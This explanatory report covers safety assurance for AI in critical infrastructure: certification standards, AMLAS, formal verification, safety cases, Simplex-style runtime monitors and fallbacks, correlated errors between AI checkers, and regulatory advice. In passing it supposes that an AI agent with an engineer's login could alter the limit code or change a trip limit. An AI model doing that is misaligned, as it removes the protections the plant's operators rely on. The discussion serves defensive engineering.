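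3. **Traceability.** They link every requirement to the design, the code and the tests that cover it. A requirement without a test is a gap, and code without a requirement has no business being there.
4. **Independent review.** Someone other than the author checks the work. IEC 61508 asks for more distance as the level rises, up to a separate organization at SIL 4.
5. **Structural coverage.** Engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Code that never ran may point to a missing test or a forgotten requirement.

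Both standards ask for more thorough coverage as the level rises:

| What the tests must exercise | IEC 61508 highly recommends it from | DO-178C requires it from |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement in the code | SIL 2 | Level C |
| Both outcomes of every decision | SIL 3 | Level B |
| The separate effect of each condition in a decision | SIL 4 | Level A |

To see what the last row means, suppose the program shuts the valve if transmitters A and B both read high, or if someone presses the stop button. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition matters:

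- A and B both high: the valve shuts.
- Only A high: it stays open.
- Only B high: it stays open.
- Only B high, with the button pressed: it shuts.

If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the two transmitters, the second test would catch it.

### Does a good process prove anything?

Careful development doesn't show how rarely the finished product fails. Suppose a company has used the same method for *n* products and all of them turned out to be dependable enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with this probability:

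(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, the estimated probability that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that all ten really did meet their targets.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that people who rely on IEC 61508 still could not agree on what compliance shows about a system's dependability. No one had gathered much evidence on which of its recommended practices work, either. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) makes the related argument that developers should produce direct evidence of dependability.

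Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. They argued that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, aviation was right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that we still have to choose between sets of practices, and that we should choose by asking which makes accidents less likely.

Service history, including aviation's record with certified software, is a better defence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very dependable software exists. Their 1993 example was American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. This record shows that careful engineers can make very dependable software, but they can't tell from it in advance whether their next product will be as good.

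Process evidence may also support more than a modest claim, because developers who hunt for faults at every step are trying to remove all of them, and software without faults never fails. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest treating good practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software has no faults. A pressure trip with a few dozen lines of code could plausibly be perfect, but a machine-learning model that recognizes images almost certainly isn't, since developers usually report how often such a model makes errors.

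### The same steps for a neural network

A neural network is a machine-learning model built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Suppose engineers want to use a neural network to spot people on a railway track from a camera at the front of the train.

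Hazard analysis works for AI as it does for conventional software. If a train uses a neural network to detect people on the track, engineers can still identify hitting someone as a hazard and ask what happens if the network misses a person or detects one who isn't there.

Writing the requirements is the first step that doesn't work for AI. Engineers can specify distances, lighting and weather, but not which patterns of pixels count as a person, so the labelled training images have to serve as the definition. If none of them shows someone lying down, they don't clearly define whether that counts as a person, and reviewers won't find the omission by reading the written requirements.

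Traceability is also lost with a neural network. An engineer can link the requirement "detect people at night" to a set of night images and a set of night tests, but not to any part of the network. Training on those images adjusts perhaps millions of weights, which also determine what the network does in daylight. In a conventional program, the links also show engineers which tests to repeat after a fix, but after retraining a network they have to repeat them all.

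Independent reviewers can still check the images, labels, training program and test results. But they would learn almost nothing from reading the weights about how the network will respond to an unusual scene.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it loses most of its meaning. A network's code consists largely of repeated multiplication and addition, so processing a single image runs nearly all of it. Engineers can instead check that their test images have switched every unit both on and off. A few well-chosen images might do that, but a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, and the images would test almost none of them.

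Pai notes that a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer for the same image, so in that sense its errors resemble ordinary bugs. But nobody knows which images will arrive, so engineers can describe the network by the share of images it gets wrong, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Pai expects aviation authorities to require numerical targets for machine-learning components, which they have not done for software. With AI, engineers therefore again face the problem of measuring how often software fails, which the standards had avoided.

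### From a hazard to test evidence

Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, is an attempt to adapt the older process to machine learning. It has six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage adds to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. If the model fails verification, the engineers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data.

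The track detector can show how the stages fit together, with invented but plausible numbers.

In the scoping stage, the engineers derive the detector's target from the hazard. Suppose the train encounters a person on the track once every 1,000 hours, and the railway will accept one missed person every million hours. The detector may then miss one person in 1,000. This target is an input to AMLAS, so the railway's wider safety work has to justify it.

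In the second stage, engineers turn the target into requirements for the network. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s each second, the train needs 200 metres to stop, plus 20 metres for a one-second reaction. If a person is visible to the camera at 300 metres, that leaves 80 metres, or four seconds, for detection, which is 12 images at three images a second. Braking for every doubtful image would cause unnecessary stops, for example for shadows, so the engineers require the network to detect a person in at least three of the 12.

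Under this rule, if errors in different images were independent, the network could miss a person in 35% of images and the detector would still overlook fewer than one person in 1,000. But the errors may not be independent, because the network may miss someone in dark clothes in fog in all 12 images. If one person in 200 is like that, the detector misses at least five in 1,000, however well it does with everyone else.

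In the data stage, the engineers collect images and check four properties, which Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe:

- **Relevance:** the images come from the same kind of camera, mounted at the same height.
- **Accuracy:** people have checked the labels.
- **Balance:** rare conditions, such as snow, appear often enough for the network to learn from them.
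- **Completeness:** the images cover every condition in which the train will run.

The developers then train the network, test it themselves and record their choices. Next, the network is verified on data that the developers have not used. By the same arithmetic as before, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. These encounters would have to be simulated, or staged with volunteers or dummies away from moving trains.

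If the engineers divide 2,995 encounters among three kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three postures, and adults and children, each of the 72 combinations gets about 42. Finding no misses in 42 encounters shows only that the miss rate for that combination is below 7%. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for every combination would take more than 215,000 encounters.

Spreading the tests evenly across conditions also weakens the overall claim. The 2,995 figure holds only if conditions appear in the tests as often as they do on the railway, but an even spread includes as much snow as clear weather. The engineers need one set of tests that matches normal running and another that concentrates on difficult cases.

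In the final stage, developers install the network on the train, test the whole system and log its errors. When the train runs at full speed, the camera might shake and blur images in a way that no earlier test included.

Pai applies similar reasoning to a real design, a neural network that spots no-entry signs at airports and warns pilots who are about to taxi past one. Pilots watch for the signs anyway, so the hazard analysis classes the loss of the warning as a minor failure and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. Of this allowance, four failures in 10,000 flights are left for signs that the network misses. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to two misses in 10,000 signs. The testing rule then calls for about 15,000 signs without a miss, even though the failure is in one of the mildest categories in aviation.

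AMLAS also has practical drawbacks. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), gathering the evidence is complex and expensive, most of the work is manual, and the method focuses more on development than on what happens later. That last weakness matters in infrastructure, where models can drift years after approval.

### Systems that learn by trial and error

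AMLAS assumes that a network learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward signal that measures how well it is doing. An engineer might train a pump controller this way because nobody knows the best action for every combination of pressure and demand, so the engineer can't label examples with the correct action.

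Imrie and colleagues extended AMLAS to such systems. The biggest change is in the data stage, which produces plans instead of datasets: one for training the agent, one for the developers' own tests, and one from an independent team for verification. The four properties of good data still apply, but mostly to the simulator, which must, for instance, reproduce the physics accurately and cover the conditions the agent will meet.

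The requirements for a controller also differ from those for an image detector. Engineers can judge a detector one image at a time, but a controller's action may be harmless by itself and dangerous as the fifth in a sequence, so they have to judge how the whole system behaves over time.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have a collision probability of at most 0.1. At 95% confidence, 29 missions without a collision would show that it meets the collision limit. Those targets suit an illustration, but showing that a controller meets an SIL 1 hourly failure rate would take hundreds of thousands of failure-free hours, and the simulator would have to be accurate about the rare events that matter most.

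### Proofs about small networks

Testing samples what a network does. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove something about every input in a range. Consider a toy controller that reads a pressure *x*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and sets a valve opening *y* using two units, *a* and *b*:

*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*b* = max(0, 1 − *x*)

*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. Neither unit can exceed 1, so a quick check shows only that *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores the fact that *a* and *b* never reach 1 at the same time. An exact check considers two cases. When *x* is below 0.5, *a* is zero and *y* = 1 − *x*. When *x* is 0.5 or above, the two units add up to *y* = *x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the limit holds for every possible reading, including untested ones.

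With two units there are at most four such cases, but with 300 there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰. Verification software can rule out most of them without examining each one. In 2017 researchers at Stanford used this approach to prove properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each of which had 300 units. Networks that process images are often thousands of times larger.

Besides the network's size, a further difficulty is stating what to prove. A limit on a valve is easy to write as a formula, but "this image contains a person" isn't. Engineers can prove something weaker, for instance that changing every pixel in a particular image by up to 1% would not change the network's answer. The proof doesn't cover other images, and if the network was wrong about the original, it will give the same wrong answer for the altered versions.

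Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a perfect proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if designers build the system to suit it. For AI, this favours small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as a model that sets a pump's speed from five sensors. Designers may have to give up some accuracy to get a network small enough to verify.

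### Standards still in progress

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology and how much influence it has on safety. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026) still listed the successor's first part among "emerging standards efforts".

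Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, it sets out a safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles that addresses hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring on the road. But it is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, say that complying with standards is not enough to justify the safety of a car in which AI handles everything from camera to steering, because validated standards for this are lacking.

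Aviation's version is called learning assurance, and it aims to control the data and the training as strictly as DO-178C controls code. EASA has set out its approach in concept papers, and an international industry committee has been writing a standard. According to Pai, the industry guidelines were still unfinished in 2025, and the existing guidance did not explain how to derive a model's performance target from an acceptable failure rate. Pai tries to fill that gap with the no-entry sign example.

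### How much of this reaches language models?

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods suit language models and agents poorly. Developers discover what such a model can do after training it, so a hazard analysis may miss abilities nobody knew about. Many of the model's tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. The supplier may also change the model without notice, so the version in service may not be the one the plant tested.

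Some of the older arithmetic still works if the task is narrow. Engineers could test a tool that summarizes outage reports for a grid operator, like the one California planned to pilot, by comparing 299 summaries with the original reports. If all 299 were right, the engineers would have 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the tool's summaries are wrong, provided that future reports resemble the sample and the supplier doesn't change the model. That would still allow an average of up to five wrong summaries on a day with 500 reports. The operator can accept that only if a wrong summary can't cause much harm before somebody checks it.

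AMLAS is harder to apply when a plant rents a language model, because the plant doesn't control the training data or the training and so can't carry out those two stages. It can still set requirements, test the finished model on the plant's tasks and monitor it in use.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues tried to build a safety case for a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). They claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and accepts safe ones. They break each claim down by situation, including junctions, overtaking and changing lanes. This gives testers a manageable list, but it covers only nine driving situations, and passengers can phrase an instruction in countless ways. In this work, the model drove only in a simulator.

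| Method | Small network with a few inputs | Image network | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failure-free tests | Works for modest targets | Works for modest targets if test images match real conditions | Works for a fixed version on a narrow task with checkable answers |
| AMLAS | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the supplier controls the training |
| Formal verification | Yes, for limits that engineers can write as formulas | Mostly limited to small changes around particular images | Not in practice |
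| Safety case | Yes | Yes | Possible, but with weaker evidence |

### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A safety case can cover any of these systems because it doesn't prescribe a particular kind of evidence. The people who write one state a claim, such as "the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000", and explain why the evidence supports it. They usually work for the company that wants approval and set out to show that the system is safe, so this flexibility leaves room for confirmation bias, the tendency to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

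In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least challenge an argument that is written down. Assurance 2.0, a newer version of the method, requires its users to record "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, and then either refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. For the track detector, one defeater might be that everybody in the test images was standing up. The engineers would have to show that the network also finds people who have fallen, or tell the railway that they don't know whether it does.

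This reply is sensible but incomplete, because somebody still has to think of the defeaters. Chen and colleagues, who use Assurance 2.0, list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its remaining problems. Reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on approval are more likely to look for inconvenient defeaters.

AI may narrow the search for hazards further, since engineers have begun to use language models for safety analysis. In one study Siddique cites, 64% of the models' responses contained something useful, but in another, only 19 to 37% of the accident scenarios that four models proposed were valid. Engineers can correct a bad suggestion, but Siddique worries more about hazards that the AI leaves out, because people who start from its list may not look beyond it. This argument is theoretical, and some of its numbers are estimates, but it is consistent with the experiment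 in which radiologists who judged an image first were less swayed by the AI. Siddique similarly recommends that the engineers and the AI analyse the system separately, and that a lead engineer compare their lists only when both are complete.

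## Can AI be added so that its failures are contained?

Engineers can seldom show that an AI system will almost never fail, but they can assume it will fail and build a simpler system around it to limit the harm. Only the simpler system then needs strict proof that it will almost never fail, and conventional methods can still provide that. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this approach for machines with learned components, because no prior testing or verification can guarantee that developers have anticipated everything such a machine will do.

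### Advice, limits, monitors and protection

Suppose a plant uses AI to help regulate the pressure in its gas tank. The most cautious design lets the AI recommend valve settings but not change them, though operators will still apply some bad recommendations.

Engineers can let an AI control a valve within hard limits. A few lines of ordinary code between the AI and the valve might reject any command to open it past 60% or move it faster than 5% a second. The code works whether a bad command comes from model drift, a bug or an attacker, as long as the AI can't change it. An AI agent with an engineer's login might be able to. Limits on single commands also don't stop a series of permitted commands from causing harm. Holding the valve 60% open may be safe for a minute but burst the tank it feeds within an hour.

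A runtime monitor deals with this by tracking the state of the plant as well as the commands. In the Simplex design, an unproven high-performance controller normally runs the plant. A monitor keeps checking whether a simple, verified controller could still take over and keep the plant safe, and hands it control before that becomes impossible. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and credit Sha with describing the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

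A protection system with its own sensors, logic and valve, like the tank's shutdown system, adds another barrier. It stops the plant, whereas the simple controller in a Simplex design tries to keep the plant running. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue for keeping safety and control separate in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect AI-controlled equipment.

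Monitors and separate protection also ease the problem that every software update weakens the earlier test evidence. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when the controller changes. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

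### One hand-over

Suppose an AI controller adjusts the tank's inlet valve, and the protection system shuts the tank down at 2.6 bar. With the valve fully open, the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a second. A monitor reads the pressure once a second from a transmitter that may read up to 0.05 bar too low. The fallback, a fixed-rule controller, closes the valve steadily over two seconds. Engineers want the fallback to act early enough that the protection system never has to shut the tank down.

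They add up the worst that could happen after the monitor lets the AI continue:

- The AI opens the valve fully just after the check, and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar before the next one.
- The pressure rises by another 0.1 bar while the valve closes, because the flow over those two seconds averages half the maximum.
- The true pressure was already 0.05 bar above the reading.

The total is 0.25 bar, so the monitor has to hand over once it reads 2.35 bar. A hand-over would then go like this:

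1. The monitor reads 2.34 bar and leaves the AI in control.
2. The AI makes an error and opens the valve fully.
3. One second later, the monitor reads 2.44 bar. It cuts off the AI's commands and connects the fallback.
4. Two seconds after that, the valve is shut. The monitor reads 2.54 bar, and the true pressure is at most 2.59, just below the shutdown limit.
5. The monitor returns control to the AI only after the pressure has fallen to, say, 2.2 bar or an operator has found the fault.

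If the monitor returned control to the AI as soon as the reading dropped below 2.35, the AI might immediately reopen the valve. Control could then switch back and forth every few seconds. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out equipment.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a general version of the monitor's check. This version tests whether the plant would stay safe if the complex controller ran it for one more interval and the simple controller ran it from then on. The plant passes this test at 2.34 bar but fails it at 2.44 bar.

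A monitor that acts only when the plant reaches the limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. If the brakes can slow a car at a rate of at most *b*, it can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed is no more than √(2*bd*). The monitor has to trigger the brakes before the car exceeds that speed, even if the wall is still far away.

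*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses that the guarantee also requires the monitor and the fallback to run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the AI and the AI's software freezes that computer, all three stop.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, which grew out of NASA research on autonomous aircraft. The standards body ASTM published it for drones in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally and presents assurance while the system runs as an alternative to assurance at the design stage.

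Nagarajan and colleagues described a draft of the second edition, which requires the monitor, the switch and the fallback to meet the assurance level that the AI's own job calls for. If an error in that job could destroy the aircraft, all three must meet the highest level. Containment therefore doesn't save the plant or airline the cost of building highly dependable software, though that software can be much simpler than the AI.

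The standard also requires a monitor and a fallback for every condition in which the AI will operate, such as each combination of speed and altitude. The monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour, and the fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, engineers have to build it or keep the AI from operating in that condition.

### What independence is worth

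A separate protection system limits the harm only if the AI's failures leave it working. Suppose a process makes *D* dangerous demands a year on its protection system, which fails with probability *p* each time. Suppose also that a share *c* of the demands come from a cause that disables the protection as well. The number of accidents a year is then:

*D* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*)

With 0.1 demands a year, a protection system that fails 1% of the time and no shared causes, the process has 0.001 accidents a year. The table shows what might happen if the plant adds an AI controller:

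| | Demands a year | Demands that also disable the protection | Accidents a year | Years between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 0.1 | None | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Error-prone AI | 0.5 | None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Error-prone AI with shared causes | 0.5 | 5% | 0.030 | 34 |
| More accurate AI with shared causes | 0.1 | 5% | 0.006 | 168 |
| Very accurate AI | 0.05 | None | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

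The error-prone AI makes accidents five times as common, and shared causes of failure multiply that rate by another six. An AI that causes a fifth as many demands as the error-prone one, but shares causes of failure with the protection system, is still slightly more dangerous than the error-prone one with independent protection. To get back to 0.001 accidents a year with 5% shared causes, the AI would have to cut demands to one every 60 years, a sixth of the existing controller's rate.

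A better protection system would hardly help if the same causes can make both it and the AI fail. Even if the protection failed only 0.1% of the time, the error-prone AI would still lead to 0.025 accidents a year, because most of them happen when a shared cause has already disabled the protection. With no shared causes, the better system would cut accidents by 90%.

Independence matters this much because the share of demands that disable the protection system, 5%, is well above the system's own 1% failure rate. If only 0.1% of demands disabled it, the error-prone AI would lead to 0.0055 accidents a year, and the AI's accuracy would matter more than the remaining dependence.

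Engineers can accidentally give the AI and the shutdown system a shared cause of failure. If both read the same pressure transmitter and it sticks at a low value, the AI opens the valve to raise the pressure, and the shutdown system doesn't act because the reading stays below its trip limit. A shared network, power supply or software update can also make both fail, as can an AI agent that is allowed to change the trip limit. Engineers can remove most of these causes with a separate transmitter, separate wiring and a connection that lets data out of the protection system but lets no commands in.

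### Can a second AI be the check?

A simple pressure limit can't judge everything an AI does. A second AI could check the first, but the check is weaker if both tend to make errors in the same situations. If each is wrong in 1% of situations and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only one situation in 10,000. If the second is also wrong in 30% of the situations where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 30 in 10,000. If this second AI replaced the protection system in the accident example, with *c* at 30%, the error-prone controller would lead to about 0.15 accidents a year, or one every six or seven years.

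Engineers faced the same question about conventional software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before all 27 were run on the same million inputs.

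Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees.

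Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. In the original study, they had concluded only that several versions may still be worth having but may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that the result might not extend to other programs.

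*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures had been independent. Agents from different companies, writing in different programming languages, made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

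Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is good at removing such an outlier. It did much less to prevent failures from the shared mistake, which still made the worst groups fail on 419 inputs.

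Those experiments tested programs written by people or AI, whereas a checker in a plant would be a model giving its own judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

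Polling more models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors are only part of the explanation.

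It isn't settled whether better models are more likely to fail in the same ways. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They found that stronger models failed in less similar ways to the other models, the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests.

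Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as those at the edge of the permitted range. This is worrying because a safety check matters most in unusual conditions.

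None of these studies tested AI in an industrial plant, and two models that read sensor data may share fewer errors than two chatbots do. But a plant that wants to count a second AI as independent would have to prove it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the highest levels of reliability.

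A second AI can still be useful as an extra check in front of the protection system. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway equipment that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A plant could likewise switch to its fallback whenever two AI systems disagree, which would catch the errors they don't share. Catching shared errors requires a check that works differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, since copies of learned components remain vulnerable to the same faults. A mechanical relief valve would differ even more from a neural network.

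### Where containment runs out

The tank's fallback can close a valve and wait, but some processes can't safely stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air but may be able to circle safely, and a spacecraft may be able to enter a safe orbit. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so circling is only a temporary fallback. During a cascading failure in a power grid, the fallback would have to balance supply and demand across the network, and a controller that can do that may be too complex to verify.

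Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture around it ensures they don't affect safety. That is true only of hazards that engineers have foreseen and built a monitor for. A waterworks might limit an AI's coagulant dose to between 10 and 50 mg per litre. This would block a dose of 500, but not a dose of 20 when ash in the river has raised the required dose to 40. The monitor could catch the second error only by working out the right dose, which is the AI's job. Engineers could instead measure the cloudiness of the treated water and divert it if it is too cloudy. That would catch a wrong dose whatever its cause, but not a contaminant that leaves the water clear.

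A monitor can also repeat the AI's errors if it relies on the AI's output. If a train's camera software misses a person on the track, a monitor that calculates stopping distances from that software's output won't detect the need to stop.

Safety limits can be so strict that they remove the benefit of adding AI. If the tank's valve took ten seconds to close instead of two, the pressure could rise by 0.5 bar during closing, and the monitor would have to hand over at 1.95 bar. If the process runs best at 2.2 bar, the AI could never take it there, and the plant might as well keep its old controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots by switching between several verified fallbacks according to the situation, which gives the unverified controller more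 room to operate. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks while the system runs. The fallback can then be a more capable controller, even a neural network, but safety depends entirely on the checks.

People can also respond to limits that are too tight by removing them. During work on Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its designers therefore let pilots choose a setting for low flying that has smaller safety margins and so gives less protection.

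The better the AI works, the less often the fallback runs, and the longer a fault in the fallback can stay hidden. Suppose such faults arise once every ten years on average. If operators test the fallback every year and repair any faults they find, it is out of order about 5% of the time. If nobody tests it for five years, the chance that it is broken by then is 39% (1 − e^(−0.5)). A working fallback can also become inadequate when the plant changes. If engineers fit a larger inlet valve that lets the pressure rise twice as fast, a monitor that still hands control to the fallback at 2.35 bar will act too late.

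Operators could deliberately run the plant on the simple fallback controller, for instance for one shift a month. This would show whether the controller can still cope with the plant as it is now, and would let operators practise without the AI.

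## What do regulators and security agencies allow?

Countries and industries differ on whether an operator must contain its AI or test the fallback behind it. Much of what governments have written specifically about AI in infrastructure is still voluntary advice, a draft, or law that does not yet apply.

### Advice from seven countries

In December 2025, CISA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published joint advice on AI in operational technology. Following it is voluntary.

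The advice is that operators should ask, before buying anything, whether established technology would do the job, and consider AI only if it would not. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, is stricter in its summary, which tells operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA (2025)).

CISA illustrates the assessment with a hypothetical company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. None of these targets measures safety. The only risk CISA lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be more dangerous, especially if staff had stopped inspecting the generator themselves.

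For the gas tank, the rest of the advice would work roughly like this:

1. The plant pushes pressure readings out of its control network to the AI, preferably over a one-way link, so that an intruder who takes over the AI can't use it to reach the valves.
2. The AI recommends a valve setting, and an operator decides whether to use it. CISA doesn't rule out letting AI move the valve, but it advises operators to limit such control without a human in the loop. A safety threshold or a second sensor can trigger the human check.
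3. The plant sets thresholds for poor AI performance, beyond which conventional automation or manual control takes over. Its emergency procedures explain how to bypass the AI.
4. Staff keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

Commands can't travel back along a one-way link, so the AI can only advise unless it runs inside the control network.

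CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is less clear whether an engineer may base a safety decision on a model's summary of outage reports.

Operators should also make suppliers disclose any AI built into their products, and ask for control over when it can be switched off. They should test the AI on separate equipment before connecting it to the live plant.

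The advice sets no acceptable error rate and no schedule for practising without the AI or testing the fallback. These omissions are understandable in a document meant for everything from dams to traffic systems, but they let a company claim to follow the advice while doing very little. CISA also says keeping people in the loop maintains their training for emergencies. Bainbridge's argument suggests this is optimistic if they only approve recommendations.

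### When European law treats AI as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Medical devices, aircraft and trains come under the Act through separate product laws.

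The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or better performance, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) came out two months before the amendment. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's examples show where it would draw the line:

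| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Control of traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | If it failed, people could be on a bridge when it collapsed |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
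| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Outage warnings for a grid control room | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |

The Commission argues that even a false outage warning would not cause an outage. This argument does not address missing warnings, which misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. A new warning tool may be one precaution among several, but after ten years control-room operators might depend on it. The clause about dangerous failures could then make the tool a safety component, but the draft does not specify how much reliance that would take.

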